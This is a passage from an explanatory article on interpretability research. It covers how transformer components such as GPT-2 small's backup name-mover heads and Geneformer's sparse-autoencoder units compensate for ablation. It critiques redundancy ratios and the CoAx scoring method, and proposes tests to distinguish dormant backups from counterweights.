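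That shows that CoAx chooses important heads, but not that they are backups. The measure counts all the damage, including the damage from deleting a head alone, so heads that always matter also score well. Choosing heads by single ablation did more damage than CoAx in three of the eight models, and the gradient method was slightly better on average.

In a second, more direct test, the researchers deleted four sets of heads in GPT-2 small, using three kinds of prompt for each, and measured each remaining head's repair by freezing that head. CoAx scores correlated positively with repair in 11 of the 12 cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. So CoAx finds backups well in the circuit where they are already known, but it predicts repair only weakly across a wider range of cases.

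### What a ratio below 1 means

A study from March 2026 seems to show much more redundancy, in a model of living cells. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, examined Geneformer, a transformer trained on the gene activity of about 100 million single cells. Kendiukhov deleted sparse-autoencoder units from layers 0, 5 and 11, alone and in combination, and recorded how strongly units in layer 17 changed. The ratio for three units is

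ratio = |d(ABC)| / (|d(A)| + |d(B)| + |d(C)|)

where d is the average change in a later unit's activity divided by its spread. The ratio averaged 0.74 for pairs. For triples it was 0.59 when all three units belonged to the same biological pathway. Out of 5,000 measured effects of triples, only seven were larger than the sum of the single effects. Kendiukhov concludes that redundancy deepens as more units are removed.

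These ratios measure activity inside the model, not how well it performs any task. They are also evidence against backups. When two units can replace each other, removing either one has a small effect and removing both has a large one, so their ratio is well above 1, like the 1.9 for the name-completion heads. A ratio below 1 means that the single effects overlap, which can happen for several reasons.

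The units may form a chain. Kendiukhov's companion paper, *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026), describes one that runs from DNA damage to the control of cell division. Deleting its unit in layer 0 changes a unit in layer 17 by −2.30, and deleting its unit in layer 5 changes the same unit by −2.66. If the layer-0 unit acts only through the layer-5 unit, deleting both would also change the layer-17 unit by about −2.66, which is 0.54 of the sum of the separate changes (2.66 / 4.96). But neither unit could replace the other, because the chain needs both. In about 80% of the effects the paper found in Geneformer, deleting a unit made a later unit less active. Kendiukhov takes this as a sign that the model's units mostly carry necessary rather than redundant information.

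Opposite effects also lower the ratio. If deleting A raises a later unit's activity by 1 and deleting B lowers it by 0.6, deleting both may raise it by 0.4. The ratio is then 0.4 / (1 + 0.6) = 0.25, even though the effects add exactly.

The fall from 0.74 to 0.59 isn't good evidence that the overlap deepens either. Suppose each of three deletions has an effect of 1, of which 0.52 is common to all three. Two together have an effect of 2 − 0.52 = 1.48, which is 0.74 of the sum of their separate effects. Three together have an effect of 3 − 2 × 0.52 = 1.96, which is 0.65 of the sum. Most of the fall would occur even if the overlap stayed the same. The results show that the units' effects overlap heavily, but distinguishing redundancy from a chain would require a different test, such as deleting one unit while holding the later ones at their normal values.

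### A recruited backup or released opposition

Even a large positive interaction doesn't show whether a later component is a backup that becomes active after the damage or, as Ahmad and colleagues argue, a counterweight that now lowers the score less. Suppose a main component adds 1 to the score, and deleting it raises a later component's contribution by 0.40. The counterweight in the table has the same values as the Mistral neuron in Ahmad and colleagues' study.

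| | Dormant backup | Counterweight |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution in the intact model | 0 | −0.79 |
| Contribution after the main component is deleted | 0.40 | −0.39 |
| Drop from deleting the main component | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Drop from deleting the later component | 0 | −0.79 |
| Drop from deleting both | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Interaction | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The interaction is the same in both cases, but deleting a dormant backup alone has no effect, while deleting a counterweight alone raises the score. The backup's effect grows from 0 to 0.40, so its CoAx score is positive, while the counterweight's effect shrinks from 0.79 to 0.39, so its CoAx score is negative. A search with CoAx therefore puts this kind of counterweight near the bottom of the list, however much it contributes to the repair.

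Both kinds of repair seem to occur in the name task. The name movers had directly contributed 2.52 to the preference for the right name. When Gong and colleagues deleted them, the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68, and that of the other 133 heads rose by about as much, from −0.77 to 0.39. In the intact model, those 133 heads together had reduced the preference for the right name, and the loss of this negative contribution accounted for about two-thirds of their change.

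The eight backups fit neither description neatly. They already supported the right name before the deletion, so they weren't fully dormant. They also don't seem to switch on suddenly. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers' output in steps and measured the average response of the backups:

| Share of the name movers' output removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of a backup's output, relative to the intact model | 1.000 | 1.038 | 1.077 | 1.114 | 1.150 |
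| Further drop from deleting a backup | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.076 | 0.090 | 0.104 |

The steps are almost equal, as Ahmad and colleagues' dose law would predict. But they are averages over eight heads and many prompts, so the average could rise in a nearly straight line even if each head switched on abruptly, at a different point for each prompt.

The two studies also report different results for one head, the seventh in GPT-2 small's eleventh layer. Gong and colleagues use it as their example of a dormant backup, because its direct contribution rose from 0.07 to 0.21. Ahmad and colleagues found no measurable response in it. The results may be compatible, because Ahmad and colleagues changed only two of the three name movers, moved them towards their values for the opposite name instead of deleting them, and measured the head's total effect.

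To separate the explanations, researchers could vary the main components in small steps on one prompt at a time and measure each later component at every step. A backup that switches on should do nothing until the main components have been weakened past some threshold, whereas a standing counterweight should respond in proportion from the first step. Researchers could also make the main components slightly stronger than normal. A dormant backup should then stay dormant, while a counterweight should oppose the answer more than it does in the intact model. Both studies only weakened or reversed the main components.
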